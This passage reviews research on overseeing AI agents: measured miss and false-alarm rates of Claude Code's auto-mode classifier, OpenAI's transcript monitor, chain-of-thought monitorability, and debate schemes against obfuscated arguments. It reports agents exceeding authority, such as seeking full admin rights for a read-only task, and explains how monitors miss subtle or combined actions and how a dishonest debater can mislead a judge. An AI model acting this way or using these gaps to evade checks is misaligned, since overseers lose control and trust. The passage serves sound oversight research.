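| Test | First stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system catches fewer actions that go too far than the first stage alone, but it avoids most of the false alarms. This tradeoff is probably necessary for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. If false alarms were independent, the first stage alone would almost certainly interrupt a session of 200 acceptable actions, while the full system would interrupt 55% of such sessions. If one action in 1,000 went too far, about 17% of the full system's blocks would be justified, compared with about 1%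 of the first stage's. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Miss rates also depend heavily on which actions are in the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 253 actions, in scenarios that varied in risk and in how much an action would affect. The automatic mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81%. It also stopped 22 of the 111 legitimate ones, so it was no more likely to stop an unauthorized action than an authorized one. Claude Opus supplied the labels and people verified them, but people can disagree about where an agent's authority ends. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6.

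The missing information is often about an action's surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier may allow something risky because the user's intention is unclear or because the system has too little information about the user's environment. Uploading code, for example, can be routine if the destination is private but a serious leak if it is public. Anthropic has since given the classifier information about where an upload will go and which unsaved changes a command would destroy.

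The check also needs the original request. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

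Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work. A model graded the harm, so its mistakes affect both figures.

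### Reviewing whole transcripts

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents by using a model to review complete transcripts after the agents have acted. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI described the system, is given the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought. It covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to limit the damage from a bad action, but not to prevent the action.

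According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for cases such as coherent scheming.

The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and found others that they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of all incidents the monitor catches, because employees are likely to report the most conspicuous ones. A subtle incident that both employees and the monitor missed would not appear in the figures. OpenAI would need to plant errors, or have people carefully review transcripts the monitor didn't flag, to estimate how many incidents it misses.

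Reading the chain of thought can help a monitor distinguish a mistake from a deliberate shortcut, and may reveal a plan several steps before the agent acts on it. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this benefit in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) with three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had influenced the model. In the second, the monitor had to work out how the model had reached its answer. In the third, it had to detect a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

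Monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer also helped, and helped more if it could read the model's reasoning. When the record was unclear, asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them improved results further.

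Those tests used models from 2025, most of which were fairly easy to monitor. The benefit may be smaller for models that are harder to monitor, such as GPT-6 Astra, or after training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning.

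## Failure analyses of mistakes that no single step contains

A judge can assess every step correctly and still approve a faulty record, because some mistakes lie in how the steps relate to the task or to each other. Neither line in the invented examples below looks wrong on its own.

| Mistake | Task | First line | Second line | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, carried out correctly | A shop sells 5 pens at $2 each and refunds 3 of them. How much does it keep? | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 × $2 = $16 | The plan adds the 3 pens instead of subtracting them |
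| Misread question | How much change does a customer get from $50 for four $12 tickets? | 4 × $12 = $48 | So the tickets cost $48 | The question asks for the change, $2 |
| Missing case | Prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n | If n is even, n² is even too | The sum of two even numbers is even | The proof never considers odd n |
| Missing action | Refund an order and tell the customer | Confirm that the order qualifies | Tell the customer that the desk is handling it | Nobody pays the refund |
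| Shifted definition | Prove a result about fractions | Section 2, on positive whole numbers: "every number is at least 1" | Section 7, on fractions: "by section 2, the number x is at least 1" | "Number" has changed its meaning |
| Actions harmless singly but not together | Find out whether a drug works | Measure its effect in 200 groups of patients | Report the group with the clearest effect | Some group will probably show an effect by chance |

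### True equations, wrong answers

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how many wrong solutions contain a false equation. The solutions came from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that got 28% of GSM8K's test problems right on its first attempt. A program extracted each equation and checked it with algebra software.

The model's first attempts at the training problems included 1,068 failures. Only 32.9% of these, or about 351, contained a false equation that the program could locate. Automatic rules sorted the failures by type, classing 254 as wrong plans and 253 as misread questions, together 47.5% of the total. Another 114 left out a needed value. The paper's abstract describes all the failures without a false equation as mistaken plans carried out correctly, but the two main classes are too small to account for all of them. The rest include solutions that broke off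 or did not address the question.

In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model wrote:

- 16 × 3 = 48
- 48 − 3 = 45
- 45 − 4 = 41
- 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true, but multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense.

Hegde's detector passed this solution. It combined the solution's wording with four checks: whether the equations are true, whether the solution uses the question's numbers, whether it computes the kind of quantity the question asks for, and whether each number was given or derived earlier. On test problems, it flagged 28% of solutions that misread the question, but it flagged solutions with a wrong plan less often than correct ones (12% compared with 18.3%).

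This is strong evidence against step checkers that only verify arithmetic and trace where numbers came from. Hegde tested no language-model judge and no PRM, so we can conclude little about a judge that reads the question and checks whether it makes sense to multiply those two numbers. A PRM trained on PRM800K, whose labels also penalize unreasonable steps, should in principle flag the first line about the eggs.

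Hegde also tried a test that goes beyond the written solution. A program turned the solution into a formula, changed one number in the question, and compared the formula's new result with the model's answer to the changed question. When the price of eggs was changed to $5 each, the formula gave 205 and the model answered 450, so the test rejected the solution. The test rejected 81% of the solutions with wrong plans or misread questions, but also 46% of the correct solutions, partly because the model often got the changed question wrong. It would also miss a misreading that the model repeated when answering the changed question.

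Mistakes like these are also hard to repair. At most 16% of the training failures had a correct opening followed by a false equation, so in most cases there was no sound beginning to keep. When the detector flagged 540 test solutions and the model tried those problems again, it fixed 58 of the 473 wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones. The net gain was 8 answers out of 1,319. If a retry fixes a share R of flagged wrong answers and spoils a share D of flagged right ones, replacing the flagged answers helps only when:

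share of flags that are justified > D / (R + D)

Here that threshold is 86%, and 87.6% of the flags were justified. A stronger model would probably repair more answers and make a different mix of mistakes, so neither the threshold nor the 47.5% should be expected to carry over.

### Reading the proof after every section has passed

A system for writing long proofs shows what its designers expect section-by-section review to miss. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, describe how models at Google divide a proof into sections and record which earlier sections each one may use. A reviewer checks each section against its assignment and the earlier sections it depends on. When all the sections have passed, a "global verifier" reads the original problem, the complete proof and the section reviews. It looks for several faults that could remain:

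- A section uses an earlier result without meeting its conditions.
- Notation or a definition changes between sections.
- The proof leaves out a case.
- The conclusion differs from what the problem asked for.
- The proof relies on a claim that a section review had disputed or accepted only conditionally.

The instructions tell the verifier that a section's approval is not a proof, and that it should read to the end even after finding a fatal gap. Several verifiers work independently, and if any one of them finds a concrete fatal defect, that is enough to reject the proof, even if all the others accept it.

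If the fault lies between two sections, the report lists both the section that supplies the claim and the section that uses it. First-error location cannot record such a pair. In the example of the shifted definition, a benchmark would have to mark section 7 as the error, even though changing either section would fix the proof.

With this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 54.0% of 300 research-level theorems, compared with 30.3% when it answered directly. The system also explores strategies, writes many drafts and revises them, so the gain can't be credited to the final reading. Lin and colleagues don't report how many faults only the global verifier caught. Their account is a useful list of possible faults, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

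### Asking whether each step serves the task

A detailed step-level check that also requires the judge to say whether each step serves the task may not catch all these mistakes, but it should work well for the egg problem. A judge that has to explain what "16 × 3" counts, and why Janet's income depends on it, would probably flag the first line.

It is harder to tell whether a step is useful in a long proof. A lemma on page 2 may have no obvious use until page 20, so a judge that can't see the later steps has to guess. Sound work also contains correct steps that make no progress, which are labeled "neutral" in PRM800K, and a judge that treated them as faults would raise many false alarms.

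The added question should also expose most misreadings, as long as the judge understands the task better than the solver did. It won't help if the task itself is misstated. Problem 728 in a well-known collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is an example. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b each larger than a given fraction of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. (The product of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n!.)

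According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the published statement of Erdős's problem omitted an upper limit on a + b, which makes the problem trivial. Choosing a = b = n makes the two products identical, and for large n the sum 2n is big enough. A judge could confirm that every step of this solution is valid and serves the stated task, and would object only after asking what Erdős meant.

AI systems later solved the intended problem, but only after people had worked out what it was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an earlier AI solution settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether this was the right one. Participants in an online forum then identified the intended version, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover that version.

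A missing case or action leaves no step for a judge to assess. If the proof about n² + n ended with "so this holds for every n", a strict judge could reject that line because it doesn't follow, but the two lines in the table make no such claim. The judge has to compare the finished record with the task to find what is missing. The step judge in Mohammadi's support desk evidently did this with the runs that stopped too early, since in 34 of them it named a step that wasn't in the record.

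When actions do harm only in combination, the judge needs to see the earlier ones. Suppose an agent tests a drug that has no effect in 200 groups of patients, and each group has a 1% chance of showing a convincing effect by luck. If the groups are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will show such an effect. Reporting a striking result is normal, so if the agent reports only that group, the judge can object only if it has seen the other 199. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use this kind of selective analysis as an example of how a research agent might break a rule that nobody thought to state.

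Sometimes no single action is decisive, even in hindsight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that an AI system can reveal a little about a hidden matter in each round of an exchange, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Limiting what each message may reveal would not prevent this, so the judge would have to keep a running total.

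The claim is therefore right about many wrong plans and misread questions. To catch the other mistakes, the judge must also see the whole record, look for omissions and consider combined effects. It could still give a verdict on every step, but it would also be judging the whole trajectory. None of these papers tests such a judge. A good first test would use the 507 training solutions that Hegde's rules classed as wrong plans or misread questions, along with correct solutions to measure false alarms.

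### Wrong somewhere, but nobody can say where

Some arguments do contain a false step, but no one can find it. This problem came up in research on debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters split large claims into smaller ones and follow one line of disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle, so the judge never has to read the whole argument.

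In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics questions under such rules. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater who denies that these factors exist can pick a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about where the factors are, and the dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones.

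Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claim:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong and the second is technically correct, because its condition isn't met. If A is true, only the second claim is wrong. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

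Checking every step would solve this problem if it were feasible. Barnes and Christiano say that with enough computing power, the debaters could write out their complete arguments and a model could check them for flaws. For RSA-2048, a complete argument by trial division would take more than 10^308 steps, which is too many for anyone to carry out even though each division is easy.

If the judge instead rejected any argument that the other side says is wrong somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument by saying the same about it. The two situations look almost identical to the judge. In two of the sound physics arguments, the debaters had written out about 30 claims and were less than halfway through. To side with the honest debater on one of the simplest claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

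### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a reply that doesn't require anyone to find the false step. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true and how likely they are to be true together. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong.

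Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, and she and Bob, the other debater, know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still reject her conclusion with certainty, without locating the error. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, so on average she gains nothing.

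Now suppose that all 100 claims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each claim is off by only one percentage point. Alice gains just 0.01 points for pointing this out. The method would have to detect very small differences in reward to separate her reliably from a dishonest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a sound argument can be put in a stable form. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion may change with probability at most:

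ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is stable. Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. For the 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100.

The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice be able to answer all the smaller claims she makes. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so each round can have only a few claims. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions. The main theorem was originally wrong because of an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

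Stability is needed only for accepting sound arguments. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the method rejects her claim even when it is true. This errs on the side of caution, but it rules out ordinary long proofs in which every step is necessary, unless someone can find a stable version.

Barnes made a similar point in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the method. She praised the technical work but doubted that it solved the examples she and Christiano had given. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

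Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have since designed a simpler method that protects against a dishonest Alice on every question. Bob can object that an argument is too unstable, or he can pick one of the smaller claims at random, with the odds weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, which is at least 1/4 in the drug example.

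They also prove a limit on how much any such method can achieve. If an argument has d levels of smaller claims, each with instability of at least ρ, a checker that may be wrong at most a share ε of the time needs at least this many human judgments:

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

For a proof with 100 necessary steps at a single level, a checker that is right 95% of the time must check at least 90 of them, even if every judgment is perfect and an honest debater is helping. This assumes that the checker can get information about a step only by requesting a judgment on it. It is also a worst-case result. A checker that focuses on the places where mistakes usually occur could check fewer steps on typical proofs, but it could then miss an error in a step it seldom checks.
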